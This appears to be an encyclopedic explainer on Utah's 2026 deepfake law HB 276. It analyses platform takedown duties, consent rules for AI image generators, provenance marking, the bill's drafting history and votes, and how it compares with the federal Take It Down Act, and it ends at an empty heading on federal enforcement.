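# Utah's 2026 law on sexually explicit deepfakes (House Bill 276)

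## What Utah enacted and the laws it adds to

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026), better known as House Bill 276 or HB 276, is a state law on sexually explicit fake images of real people. A website or app that hosts users' posts must take down such a fake within 48 hours of a valid report from the person depicted. An online AI service may not give a user a sexual fake of a real person unless that person agreed beforehand. People who appear in fakes can sue companies that break either rule. The second half of the law covers much more than sexual images. It deals with provenance data, which is information attached to or embedded in a file that records the file's origin and edits. HB 276 regulates companies; it creates no new crime and gives victims no claim against the individual who made or posted the fake.

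The Utah House gave the bill its final vote on 5 March 2026, according to the bill tracker of the Better Utah Institute, a policy group in the state. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) dates the governor's signature to 24 March. In April, Giles (2026), in *Matters that Matter*, a column in the *Daily Herald*, counted the law among the session's good news for crime victims. The 48-hour rule comes from a federal statute, the Take It Down Act of 2025, and HB 276 expressly leaves the federal takedown requirements as they are. Utah mainly added rules for AI services and a right to sue. Utah Public Radio's *Utah targets explicit deepfake images with new takedown law*, also from April, is therefore only partly right to describe the state as moving ahead of federal regulators. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

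### Deepfakes, nudify apps and whom to regulate

A deepfake is a picture, video or recording in which software has altered or invented a real person's appearance or voice convincingly enough to pass as genuine. A nonconsensual intimate image is a nude or sexual picture of someone that another person shares without permission. HB 276's rules on intimate images concern material that is both, which Utah law calls a "counterfeit intimate image". The term excludes real private photographs posted by an ex-partner and non-intimate deepfakes, such as a faked speech by a politician.

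The state's code now defines that term in two ways. The criminal code lists the body parts and acts that an image must appear to show, while HB 276 borrows the federal definition of a "digital forgery". In principle, a picture could therefore count as counterfeit in a criminal prosecution but not in a civil suit under HB 276, or the other way round.

A nudify app makes such fakes by taking a user's photograph of a clothed person and using an AI model to add an invented nude body beneath the real face. Opponents of banning these apps tend not to defend them. In *nudify*, a series of posts on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick (2026) argues that Minnesota's ban is unconstitutional, but also that people should shun the apps and the use of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to put people in bathing suits.

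A legislature can address sexually explicit deepfakes by punishing the person who makes or shares them, which is where most people would put the blame. But prosecutors must first identify that person, who may be anonymous or abroad, and then prove what he or she knew. A conviction does not by itself remove the picture from any server. A legislature can instead place duties on the companies whose tools produce the fakes and whose sites display them. Companies are easier to find, and they can delete the pictures. But a company usually can't tell from a picture whether the person in it agreed, so a strict duty gives it a reason to delete lawful material as well. A federal law, Section 230, also generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. From 2021 to 2025, Utah relied almost entirely on punishing individuals.

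### Utah's earlier and companion laws

Utah's *Intimate Image Distribution Prohibition* (2021) made it a crime to distribute a counterfeit intimate image. A prosecutor has to show that the defendant distributed the image knowingly or intentionally, and knew or reasonably should have known that it would cause a reasonable person distress or harm. The person depicted must not have consented to the distribution, and the defendant must have created or provided the image without that person's knowledge and consent. A first offense is a class A misdemeanor, the most serious grade short of a felony. A second conviction from a separate episode is a third-degree felony, the lowest felony grade, and so is a first offense if the person depicted is under 18. The law also made the crime a domestic violence offense when one cohabitant commits it against another.

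The crime lies in distributing. Somebody who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on a laptop commits no offense under this section. The section also left it unclear whether a nudify service "distributes" a fake when it returns the file to the user who ordered it. (HB 276 settles that question for its own purposes, by defining distribution to include exactly that.)

The 2021 law also contains an early, weak form of takedown. It exempts hosting companies from prosecution only if, among other conditions, they remove a counterfeit image immediately when notified by police, prosecutors or the person depicted. This gives hosts some reason to act on a complaint, but the section gives the person complaining no reporting channel and no right to sue. Internet providers and other online services that merely transmit data or connect people have a separate exemption that doesn't require removal.

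The 2021 definition covered an image that someone had "edited, manipulated, or altered" to depict a person. That wording fits a face pasted onto another body, but less clearly fits an image that a model generates from scratch. In 2024, Senate Bill 66, the Utah Legislature's *Criminal Offense Amendments* (2024), added the word "generated". House Bill 148, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Pornographic Images Amendments* (2024), added computer-generated video to this definition and to those of genuine intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Its sponsor, Representative Ariel Defay, later sponsored HB 276. Neither 2024 law extended the offense to making a fake or gave victims their own right to sue.

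Threatening to publish a fake can also do harm, even if no one publishes it. HB 13, the Utah Legislature's *Sexual Extortion Amendments* (2025), made a threat to distribute a counterfeit intimate image a basis for the crime of sexual extortion. Its sponsor, Representative Ryan Wilcox, told the House that when lawmakers wrote the extortion statute for intimate images, "we didn't contemplate someone making fake ones and using those", as Deseret News' *Utah House rules that AI generated porn qualifies as sexual extortion* (2025) reported. The governor signed the bill on 27 February 2025, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2025).

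The change probably matters most for blackmail over money. The statute already covered threats to a victim's reputation when the aim was to force the victim into sexual acts or into producing sexual images, and this presumably included threats to post a convincing fake. But the clause on extorting a "thing of value" covered only threats to distribute an intimate image or video of the victim. For an adult offender, the basic crime is a third-degree felony, rising to a first-degree felony if the victim is a child or a vulnerable adult. Online services are not liable under the section for content their users provide. Another 2026 law, HB 221, extends sexual extortion to refusing a victim's request to delete intimate images, according to an AI-written summary on the Better Utah Institute's tracker.

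All of these are criminal laws, so the state decides whether to bring a case. Since 1981, Utah has also had a civil claim for abuse of a person's identity, originally a remedy for false endorsements in advertising. SB 271, the Utah Legislature's *Unauthorized Artificial Intelligence Impersonation Amendments* (2025), extended that claim to AI recreations of a person's face, voice or appearance. The available remedies include injunctions, proven damages, exemplary damages and attorney fees. But the claim covered only content that served advertising, fundraising or sales and suggested that the person endorsed it or took part, so it would not cover a fake nude that a classmate posted out of spite. SB 271 also exempted online services from liability for content that others provide.

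SB 256, the Utah Legislature's *Identity Protection Modifications* (2026), removed much of the commercial limit. It has been in force since 6 May 2026, so for now it does more for victims of sexual deepfakes than HB 276 does. Under SB 256, publishing or transmitting a person's likeness counts as abuse if done with actual knowledge that the person did not authorize the use. Knowingly selling or distributing a tool also counts as abuse if the tool's intended primary purpose is to create unauthorized content with someone's identity, a description that seems to fit nudify apps well.

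Both provisions are weaker than they look. The first does not apply if a clear and conspicuous notice discloses that the content is a simulation, so a caption reading "AI-generated" may defeat the claim, even though a labeled fake nude can be about as humiliating as an unlabeled one. The second makes selling the tool an abuse, but the sections that let a victim sue allow an action against a person who published the content or caused its publication. It is doubtful that a victim can use them against a seller who did neither. The exemption for online services also remains. SB 256's separate defamation provisions limit the plaintiff to actual damages if the publisher removes digitally created content within ten days of notice, whereas HB 276's removal deadline is two days.

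Children have stronger protection. HB 289, the Utah Legislature's *Child Sexual Abuse Material Amendments* (2026), is another of Defay's bills. The governor signed it on 24 March, according to the Better Utah Institute, and it took effect on 6 May. In 2024 Utah added artificially generated content to its general definition of child sexual abuse material, according to MultiState's *AI Policy Overview Utah*. HB 289 replaced that language with separate offenses.

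A doctored picture that makes a real, identifiable child appear to engage in sexually explicit conduct still falls under the general definition of child sexual abuse material. The new category, "apparent" child sexual abuse material, covers realistic images in which the child has prepubescent features or appears to be under 12, and prosecutors need not prove that the child exists. Possessing it is a second-degree felony. Producing or distributing it is a first-degree felony, or a second-degree felony if the offender is under 18. A realistic image of an invented 15-year-old would normally fall outside this category, but it may fall under another new offense, which covers any kind of sexual depiction of a minor that is legally obscene.

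Utah punishes making, keeping or sharing sexually explicit fakes of children. For fakes of most adults, it is still a crime only to distribute them. HB 276 targets the companies that generate these images or leave them online after a complaint, which have faced little legal risk under state law.

### What HB 276 contains

The law creates two acts. The Digital Voyeurism Prevention Act covers platforms and AI services that deal in counterfeit intimate images, and the Digital Content Provenance Standards Act covers records of where content came from.

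| Companies covered | Main duty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Covered platforms: sites and apps that mainly host users' content | Offer a way to report fakes, remove a reported fake within 48 hours, and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies | A person injured by the violation, or the heirs of one who has died |
| Generation services: online services that let users make intimate images with AI on the operator's computers | Get the depicted person's consent before delivering a fake, check that person's identity, and keep the record for at least seven years | A person injured by the violation, or the heirs of one who has died |
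| Large online platforms, with more than 2 million monthly users | Detect standard provenance data, let users inspect it, and not knowingly strip it out where that is feasible | Utah's Division of Consumer Protection |
| Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Put a marking that software can read into new recordings, for devices produced for sale in Utah from 2028 | Utah's Division of Consumer Protection |
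| Developers of public generative AI systems with more than 1 million monthly users | Put such a marking into the images, video and audio that their systems create or substantially modify | Utah's Division of Consumer Protection |

A separate section directs the state's chief information officer to set provenance standards for state agency websites where fraudulent media could harm residents.

A victim who wins a lawsuit can recover attorney fees and actual damages, including damages for emotional distress, plus punitive damages if the violation was willful, reckless or malicious. A victim can sue without proving actual damages. The law also has a safe harbor, which shields companies that meet certain conditions, and it requires the complaint to state specific facts showing why the safe harbor does not apply. Defay told Utah Public Radio that these protections were meant to shield companies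 from frivolous suits, and that she had worked with almost every large technology company operating in Utah.

May Kennedy, chief of staff of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group that favors lighter regulation, told the same station that the language is too vague and that smaller builders will avoid Utah as a result. Her complaint has some basis. The 48-hour limit is exact, but a generation service's protection depends on "reasonable safeguards" and partly on "widely accepted industry standards", and the law defines neither phrase. Scott Stornetta, who heads SureMark Digital, an identity verification company in Provo, called the bill well researched and its protections for legitimate businesses reasonable. Because HB 276 requires generation services to verify identities, his approval carries a little less weight than a disinterested small firm's would.

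Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can fine companies up to $2,500 for each violation of the provenance act. The Digital Voyeurism Prevention Act is not on the list of laws the division enforces, and it does not assign enforcement to any other state agency. If a platform ignores a report of a fake nude, the person in the picture will have to bring any case under state law.

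## How the bill changed before it passed

The bill that Representative Ariel Defay introduced in January 2026 would have given plaintiffs a much stronger case than the final law does. Those who won would have received at least $5,000 from a platform, or $10,000 from a generation service, for each violation, even without proof of any loss. Legislators then rewrote the whole bill twice, in versions that Utah calls substitutes. Defay's own substitute of 11 February removed the guaranteed sums and added most of the protections that companies now have. Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the bill in the Senate, proposed the second substitute on 4 March, and that text became law.

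| | Introduced bill, 16 January | First substitute, 11 February | Second substitute, 4 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed damages per violation | $10,000 to $100,000 from generation services; $5,000 to $50,000 from platforms | None | None |
| Platform's duties after a report | Disable access within 48 hours, investigate within seven days, then delete the fake and block "substantially similar" reposts | Follow the federal procedure: remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies | As in February |
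| Platform that knows of a fake but has received no report | Liable | No express liability | No express liability |
| Images covered | Utah's own broad definition | Utah's definition plus the federal one | The federal definition only |
| Protections for companies | One sentence on platforms that follow the takedown procedure in good faith | Safe harbors and a heightened pleading standard | As in February, plus an exemption for services that block intimate images altogether |
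| Burden of proof | Courts presume that a platform that failed to follow the takedown procedure after a report knowingly allowed the fake, unless the platform shows otherwise | Shifts to a generation service once the plaintiff proves that it made and delivered the fake without consent | No special rule |
| Start date | 6 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

### What the introduced bill demanded

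The guaranteed sums in the introduced bill, which the Utah Legislature (2026) printed on 16 January, were statutory damages, amounts that a law sets in advance so that a plaintiff need not prove what an injury cost. They came on top of actual damages, punitive damages and attorney fees. They would have mattered a good deal because the harm from a fake nude is largely distress and humiliation, which are hard to value in money. Each delivery of a fake by a generation service was a separate violation, so a nudify app that delivered 100 of them faced between $1 million and $10 million in statutory damages if everyone depicted sued. A court had to consider the service's revenue when it chose a figure, but it could not go below the minimum.

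A platform that received a report had 48 hours to disable access to the image and seven days to investigate whether the person in it had consented. If the person had not, the platform had to delete the image permanently and prevent the reposting of "substantially similar" images of the same person. Preventing reposts was the most demanding duty because it meant screening new uploads indefinitely. Software can often recognize a known picture after someone crops or recolors it, but a second fake made from a different photograph is a new picture, and the bill did not say whether it would count as "substantially similar."

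Platforms could also be liable without a report. A woman could sue the platform if a moderator came across a fake of her, knew she had not agreed to it, and left it up. The bill's definition of "platform" covered almost any site that offered content and let users interact with it. On a literal reading, that included a newspaper site with a comment section.

The definition of an intimate image was also loose. It covered sexually explicit conduct, which included "partial nudity", so a doctored picture of a shirtless man would arguably have qualified. Probably nobody wanted a $10,000 minimum award for such a picture, and companies had good reason to ask for a rewrite on this point.

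### The February rewrite

The Utah Legislature's first substitute version of the bill, timestamped 5:42 p.m. on 11 February, the evening before the first committee hearing, removed statutory damages. It kept a sentence from the old remedy sections saying that a plaintiff does not have to allege or prove actual damages. That sentence made sense when she could collect a fixed sum in statutory damages instead. Now a plaintiff who proves no loss can still win an injunction, an order to destroy the image and her attorney fees, but she is not guaranteed any payment beyond those fees.

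The substitute also made suing riskier. The introduced bill let only plaintiffs recover attorney fees. Under the February substitute, a platform that establishes its safe harbor before trial also recovers its fees. If a court dismisses a complaint for lack of specific facts and the amended complaint fails for the same reason, the case ends for good, and the company recovers what it spent on the second motion to dismiss. A victim with weak evidence and little money may reasonably decide not to sue.

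The changes that softened the bill came from Defay, its sponsor. They are consistent with her stated aim of preventing frivolous suits and with her work with large technology companies, though it is unclear which company asked for which change. The February rewrite added almost all of the business protections that Scott Stornetta of SureMark Digital praised.

Adopting the federal takedown procedure spared platforms a second, slightly different set of rules, but victims lost the ban on similar reposts. People who post lawful images lost the seven-day investigation, which would have required platforms to look into consent before permanently deleting anything. The effect of losing the investigation is limited because the federal 48-hour removal rule applies regardless of Utah law.

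Lawmakers also removed the rule about platforms that already knew of a fake, but not completely. A platform now "knowingly allows" a fake if it receives a report and then fails to follow the takedown procedure. But the section on pleading still covers plaintiffs who sent no report, who should allege that the platform had actual knowledge of the image and failed to take reasonable steps to remove it within 48 hours. A victim could argue that lawmakers would not have described such a complaint if it could never succeed. A platform could answer that a rule about pleading does not create a duty, and that the substitute expressly does not expand the federal takedown requirements. The platform's argument looks stronger, but a court could accept either one.

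The February edits loosened two duties for generation services. The bill originally required them to obtain and "verify" consent through a system that "verifies" the identity of the person giving it. They now have to obtain consent through a system that "assures" that person's identity "with reasonable accuracy". The summary at the top of the Utah Legislature's enrolled copy, the official final version, still mentions "obtaining and verifying consent", which makes the duty sound stricter than it is. The bill also originally required generation services to warn users about the consent rules and the penalties before processing each request for a counterfeit intimate image, but now they only have to take reasonable measures to inform users.

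Lawmakers also narrowed the provenance half of the bill. They removed file-sharing platforms from the large online platforms that must detect and display provenance data. They also dropped a rule from the January text for developers who license their AI systems to other companies. It gave a developer 96 hours to revoke a license after learning that the licensee had disabled the system's ability to mark its output.

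Two committees then made narrower changes. On 12 February, the Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee added the words "by a generation service" to a sentence declaring that distributing a fake without consent violates a person's reasonable expectation of privacy (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). The sentence had previously covered distribution by anyone. The earlier wording gave victims no right to sue individuals who posted fakes, but it might have helped a plaintiff who brought an ordinary privacy claim against one.

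On 26 February, the Senate's technology committee exempted AI systems from the marking rules if their developers use them only inside their own business and do not open them to the public (Utah State Senate, 2026). This changed little, if anything, because the rules already applied only to publicly accessible systems.

### The March rewrite

Cullimore's version, the Utah Legislature's second substitute, mostly brought Utah's terms into line with federal law. In the February text, a counterfeit intimate image "includes" what the federal Take It Down Act calls a digital forgery, and the March text changed "includes" to "means." This removed Utah's own, wider definition, which had covered a fake image of a shirtless man.

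The federal term also covers only images that a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic ones, a requirement the January bill lacked. A crude paste-up or an obvious cartoon could have led to liability under the introduced bill but can't under the enacted law, whether it is humiliating or harmless. The second substitute also limited "generate" to the use of AI, whereas earlier drafts had included ordinary digital editing tools. The rules on generation services therefore don't apply to an online photo editor with no AI features.

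The burden shift is harder to assess. Under the first substitute, once a plaintiff proved that a service had made and delivered a fake of her without her consent, the service had to show that it had followed its own published policy against such images. This made sense because the service holds the evidence about what happened inside it.

The second substitute deleted that provision. It kept the opening words of the safe harbor, which protect a generation service only if it "demonstrates" that it meets the conditions, including the condition that it followed its policy. A victim can therefore argue that the deletion changed nothing, and a service can reply that lawmakers must have had a reason to remove an explicit rule. The victim's reading fits the remaining words better, but the two sides can now litigate a point that the deleted provision had settled.

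The new exemption fixed a problem in the February text, which required a service to have a working consent system to qualify for the safe harbor, even if it refused to make nudes of anyone. A mainstream image generator would have had to collect and store permissions for pictures it never meant to supply, just to be protected when a user occasionally got around its filter. The second substitute excuses a service from this requirement if it has a written policy and "reasonable technical safeguards that categorically prevent" intimate images. How much protection the exemption gives is uncertain, because a victim could argue that a filter that let through a fake of her did not "categorically prevent" such images, while the service could argue that its safeguards only had to be reasonable.

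The final version of the bill is roughly similar in substance to the February text but very different from the January one, which had different remedies, different takedown duties and a much wider definition of the images it covered. An AI-written summary on the Better Utah Institute's bill tracker describes the final version as substantively similar to an earlier draft, which is badly wrong if applied to the January text. The victim's right to sue and the other remedies survived from January to March, as did an unusually long time limit. A victim may sue until ten years after the violation or three years after she discovered it or reasonably should have, whichever is later.

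### Who voted for it

| Date in 2026 | Vote | Yes | No | Absent | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | House committee | 5 | 1 | 4 | First substitute, amended |
| 20 February | Full House | 66 | 0 | 9 | First substitute, amended |
| 26 February | Senate committee | 5 | 0 | 3 | First substitute, amended |
| 4 March | Full Senate | 23 | 3 | 3 | Second substitute |
| 5 March | House agreement to the Senate's changes | 66 | 0 | 9 | Second substitute |

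These totals are weak evidence of support for Defay's original bill, because the House committee replaced it before making any recommendation and no committee or chamber voted on passing it. The votes do show that a version without statutory damages, and with strong protections for companies, had almost no opposition.

The reasons for the four no votes are unclear, but the order of votes in the House committee narrows the possibilities for one of them. According to the roll-call list on PolicyRisk, a private bill-tracking site, the committee voted 6–0 to adopt the substitute, 6–0 to amend it, and then 5–1 to recommend the result. The dissenter had apparently voted for the softer text but still did not want to send it to the floor. That member may have objected to regulating these companies at all, or may have accepted the rewrite as an improvement but still had doubts about the details. Nobody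 voted no when the full House took up the bill eight days later, so the dissenter had either decided to support it or was among the nine absent members.

The three senators opposed the mildest of the three texts, which they had very little time to study. The second substitute is timestamped 4:54 p.m. on 4 March, and the Senate passed it that day, suspending its usual rules to combine two stages of debate. The House accepted the changes the next day. The rush may explain some of the issues the law leaves unresolved, such as the pleading rule for victims who sent no report, although that rule had been in the text since February.

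### Will small firms avoid Utah?

May Kennedy of the Abundance Institute expects vague language to keep smaller builders away. A size threshold would have been the simplest way to address her concern. The final law has two, one for AI developers and one for online platforms, but both are in the provenance act. Makers of cameras and phones have no size threshold, but they must comply only as far as is technically feasible and in line with widely adopted standards.

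The Digital Voyeurism Prevention Act has no threshold for anyone. One person who runs an image generator on rented servers has the same duties as a company the size of xAI, provided that the generator can produce intimate images of real people. A court must consider a platform's size and resources when it decides whether the platform acted in good faith, so a small forum gets some allowance. No equivalent provision exists for generation services. The introduced bill did at least require courts to weigh a generation service's revenue when setting statutory damages, and that consideration vanished along with the damages. (A court may still consider "other relevant factors" in deciding whether a service qualifies for the safe harbor, and size could be one of them.)

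Kennedy is right that the vaguest parts of the law apply fully to small AI firms. A startup can't know in advance which safeguards a judge will find reasonable, and it is less able than a large company to pay lawyers to find out.

Her prediction that such firms will stay away is less convincing. A small firm with no interest in sexual images can block them and claim the uncertain March exemption. To avoid the state, a cautious firm would also have to turn away Utah users, and probably their photographs too, because the Digital Voyeurism Prevention Act does not limit lawsuits to companies located there. That is a lot of business to give up over a law with no minimum damages and several ways to end a weak case early. Kennedy's warning would have been much stronger against the January bill, under which a single fake could have cost a two-person company at least $10,000 plus the victim's legal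 fees.

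## What platforms must do when an image is reported

Federal law already requires platforms to remove reported fake nudes within 48 hours. From 1 January 2027, HB 276 will also let the person depicted sue in Utah when a platform fails to do so. Section 13-72b-301 of the Utah Code forbids a covered platform to "knowingly allow" the distribution of a counterfeit intimate image without the consent of the person in it. A platform breaks this rule if it receives a proper notice and then fails to follow the takedown procedure in section 302.

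Section 302 requires platforms to comply with section 3(a) of the federal *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which sets out who can report an image and what the report must contain. Section 302 adds little procedure of its own.

### Which sites and apps the duty covers

A covered platform is a website, online service or app that serves the public and meets either of two tests. Most will qualify because they primarily provide a forum for material from users, such as messages, videos, images, games or audio. A site also qualifies if it publishes, hosts or makes available nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of its business, even if its owner supplies all of them.

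The definition excludes internet providers and email. It also excludes a site that consists mainly of material its operator has chosen, if any comment or chat function is incidental to that material. A newspaper with a comment section therefore has no takedown duty under either law, although Utah's January bill would arguably have covered it. A site that deals in nonconsensual images can't use this exclusion.

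Companies that run several services are harder to classify. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, read the definition as applying to each service separately, so a retailer with a public photo-sharing app could be covered for the app but not for the shop. They add that nobody yet knows how broadly the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the federal duty, will interpret "service". Like HB 276, the federal act doesn't exempt small platforms. The FTC can also enforce the takedown duty against nonprofits, which it usually can't pursue.

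HB 276 cites section 3 of the federal act for the definition of "covered platform", but the definition is in section 4. A platform's lawyer may point out the error, but this probably won't help, because the federal act defines the term only once and Utah's meaning is clear.

### Which pictures count

Utah's law gives "counterfeit intimate image" the same meaning as "digital forgery" in the federal act. The image must be an intimate visual depiction of an identifiable person, created or altered with software, AI or other technological means. A reasonable person viewing it as a whole must also find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual".

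A person is identifiable if the image shows her face, likeness or another distinguishing feature. The federal act gives a unique birthmark as an example, so a fake image of a body without a face could qualify if it shows a tattoo that people recognize as hers.

Congress took its definition of "intimate visual depiction" from a 2022 statute that lets victims sue over private images, the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*. The term covers pictures of a person's "uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus, or post-pubescent female nipple", the display or transfer of sexual fluids, or a person engaging in sexually explicit conduct.

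The requirement that a fake be convincing excludes pictures in which the software got the anatomy obviously wrong, but small errors that only an expert would spot should not matter.

If someone posts a realistic fake nude with the caption "AI-generated", the caption is probably irrelevant, because the test compares one depiction with another and a caption doesn't change how the body looks. The platform could argue that no reasonable person would mistake the captioned image for a photograph. That argument is stronger for a large watermark across the picture, which is part of what the viewer sees. The Senate's version of S. 1837, a separate bill in the U.S. Congress, expressly counts a convincing fake as a forgery regardless of labels, disclosures or context. Neither the Take It Down Act nor HB 276 has such a provision.

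The federal duty may also go further than Utah's on obvious fakes. The federal takedown section covers any "intimate visual depiction" that someone published without consent. That definition does not require the picture to be convincing, and the section never uses the term "digital forgery". On a literal reading, a platform might therefore have to remove a clumsy fake nude under federal law but not under Utah law. The FTC doesn't seem to read the section this way. Its guide for businesses describes the act as covering real intimate images and "digital forgeries", and a platform could reasonably take that to exclude obvious fakes.

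### Does a fake bikini picture qualify?

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a clothed colleague to an image generator, asks for a version in a bikini, and posts the result. A bikini covers every body part on the federal list, so the picture can qualify only if it shows sexually explicit conduct, even if it looks entirely real and the colleague finds it degrading.

The U.S. Code includes the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals or pubic area in that term. According to a note in the Code, Congress declared in 1994 that "exhibition" in the child pornography statutes is not limited to nudity, or even to pictures in which the outline of the body shows through clothing. A lawyer could therefore argue that a fake in which the colleague spreads her legs toward the camera is intimate even though clothing covers those areas. The argument is not strong when the person depicted is an adult, since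 Congress was concerned with the sexual exploitation of children, but a court could accept it.

A bikini fake showing an ordinary beach pose does not qualify under any reading. A transparent bikini is a closer case because a court might treat a visible nipple as uncovered, though the dictionary definition of "uncovered" would support the platform. Neither 48-hour rule therefore applies to most bikini fakes, and the colleague has to rely on the platform's own policies or on another claim, such as the one SB 256 created for unauthorized uses of a person's identity.

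### From the report to the deadline

Suppose a woman in Utah finds a realistic fake nude of herself on a public forum. She fills in the forum's reporting form at 9:00 on Monday, 4 January 2027, the first Monday after HB 276 takes effect. According to the FTC, she does not need an account to report the image, because the act also protects people who do not use the platform.

Her report has to be in writing and has to contain four things:

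- her signature, which can be electronic
- enough information for the forum to find the picture, such as a link to the post
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the picture is nonconsensual, with any relevant information that would help the forum determine this
- contact details

A person who reports an image doesn't have to swear an oath, file a police report, prove who posted it or provide a copy of her driver's license. If a moderator asks for the license, she may choose to send it, but the act doesn't pause the platform's deadline while the moderator waits.

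The 48 hours start when the forum receives a valid request, so they run from 9:00 on Monday to 9:00 on Wednesday. Congress required removal "as soon as possible", with 48 hours as the outer limit, so a forum that could easily delete the picture on Monday afternoon should not wait until Wednesday. Nights, weekends and holidays count, so if she had reported the picture at 9:00 on a Friday, the deadline would be 9:00 on Sunday. A forum with one volunteer moderator could find that hard to meet.

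An incomplete report is a bigger risk for her. If she forgets to sign the form and doesn't add her signature until 17:00 on Monday, the forum can say that it had no valid request until then, which moves the deadline to 17:00 on Wednesday. The act doesn't expressly require a platform to tell people what is missing. The FTC advises platforms to number each request and explain any refusal, which would help, but the act contains neither instruction.

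The federal act accepts reports only from the person depicted or from someone authorized to act for them, such as a lawyer. A complaint from the person's sister doesn't start the platform's deadline unless she has that authority. Utah's section 302 mentions only reports from the person depicted, but because it incorporates the federal procedure, an authorized representative's report should count there too.

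Now suppose that at 16:00 on Monday the man who posted the picture tells the forum that she agreed to it. ZwillGen, a law firm, points out that the act provides little guidance on what evidence a platform should consider or how much it should investigate. In practice the forum has a good reason to delete the picture. Congress protected platforms from claims over good-faith removals, even if the picture turns out to be lawful, as long as the circumstances made unlawful publication apparent. Keeping a reported picture online brings no equivalent protection. (The same incentive applies when a report is false.)

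The man's story could also expose a mismatch between the two laws. Perhaps she agreed to the making of the fake, as a private joke with a partner, but never to its publication. The federal takedown section concerns consent to publication, while Utah's definition of consent, which legislators seem to have written with AI services in mind, refers to the "generation" of the image. A platform could argue that she consented in Utah's sense. She would answer that Utah also lets people revoke consent at any time, and that a takedown request clearly does so.

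The forum must remove the picture by 9:00 on Wednesday. It doesn't have to delete the rest of the post, so her name and the name of her hospital could stay. Neither law requires it to suspend the man's account. Hiding the picture only from visitors in Utah would probably not count as removal, because everyone else could still see it on the forum.

If the picture is still up after the deadline, the person shown in it can complain through an FTC website. One report can cover up to five images if they are all on the same platform. The complaint won't directly remove the picture, because the FTC tells consumers that only platforms can do that. The person may also be able to sue under HB 276.

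Under the final provision of section 302, a platform that follows the procedure in good faith is not liable for actions it took in accordance with the section "before receiving notice". This protection covers little, because the duty to remove a picture starts only when the platform receives notice. The separate safe harbor in section 304 will be more useful to platforms.

### Copies of the same picture

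The person who reports an image may have found only one of several copies on the platform. The federal act requires the platform to make reasonable efforts, within the same 48 hours, to identify and remove "any known identical copies". HB 276 requires reasonable efforts to identify and remove "any identical copy", without the word "known". Whether that difference matters depends on what "known" means in the federal act.

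A platform could argue that a copy is "known" only if someone at the company has already seen it or a user has pointed it out, so it has no duty to search. That is the ordinary meaning of "known", but it fits badly with the duty to "identify" copies, since a platform doesn't need to identify copies it already knows about. The FTC interprets the act more broadly, saying that people who report a picture do not have to report the duplicates and that the platform has to find them. Under that interpretation, the two laws require nearly the same thing.

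If a court rejected that interpretation, the nurse could argue that Utah deliberately left out "known" and so required a search. But section 306 provides that the Utah rules do not "expand or modify" the federal takedown requirements, and section 302 presents its list of duties as a description of the federal ones, so the forum would probably win. The different wording therefore matters only if a court reads the federal duty narrowly and treats Utah's as independent of it, which is possible but not something a victim should count on.

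The word "identical", which appears in both laws, is probably a more serious limit. A cropped or resized copy is a different file. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Orrick, notes that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is also unclear and suggests that platforms consider tools that detect altered copies.

Neither law expressly requires a platform to stop new uploads. If the forum removes every copy by Wednesday and another user reposts the fake on Thursday, the nurse will most likely need to send a second report, with a new 48-hour deadline. The FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* encourages platforms to "consider" technology that blocks reposts but does not require it. The nurse can also use StopNCII.org, a free service. According to the FTC, it makes a digital fingerprint of a picture and shares the fingerprint with participating platforms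 so they can block matches, which helps her only if the forum is one of them.

### How Utah's duty differs from the federal one

| | Take It Down Act | HB 276 |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures covered | Real intimate images and fakes | Fakes only |
| Platforms must comply from | 19 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who enforces the duty | FTC | The injured person, or that person's heirs |
| What a platform risks | Civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation | Actual damages, attorney fees and sometimes punitive damages |
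| What counts as a violation | A failure to "reasonably comply" | A failure to comply after a valid notice |

Congress enacted the 48-hour takedown rule ten months before Utah's governor signed HB 276, and platforms had to follow it more than seven months before Utah's version takes effect. Utah Public Radio was therefore wrong to report that Utah was moving ahead of federal regulators on takedown. The federal duty also covers more pictures than Utah's, though the station described federal removal law as applying only in limited cases. The station had a better point about the making of fakes, which the Take It Down Act does not prohibit.

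If the nurse's picture were a real nude that a former partner had leaked, the forum would have the same federal deadline, but HB 276 would not help her. A platform facing a Utah lawsuit therefore has a reason to suggest that the picture is real. The plaintiff may then have to prove that it is fake, which could be difficult because the law covers only fakes that are hard to tell from photographs.

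The definition of a digital forgery also includes pictures made by "modifying" or "altering" an authentic one. A real nude photo with a new face clearly qualifies. A real nude photo of the nurse that AI has only sharpened might also qualify on a literal reading, which would bring it under HB 276. A court may well resist that reading, because the picture isn't false in any way that matters to her.

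The word "reasonably" may matter more than "known". Suppose the forum has a good reporting system and a clean record but removes the fake at 10:00 on Wednesday, an hour late. The FTC would have to show that the forum failed to "reasonably comply" with the federal act, and it might not try. Under section 301 of HB 276, all that matters is whether the forum complied after receiving notice, and it did not. The forum could respond that Utah promised not to expand the federal requirements. But Congress put "reasonably" in the section on FTC enforcement, not in the 48-hour rule itself, so a Utah court could apply the exact deadline without changing the federal rule.

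For victims, the main addition is the right to sue. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, an article from the National Association of Attorneys General, explains that the federal act has no express right of this kind. The federal claim created in 2022 covers real intimate images, but courts have not settled whether it also covers fakes. At present, a victim whose report a platform ignores has to rely on the FTC to act.

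### Federal enforcement to December 2026

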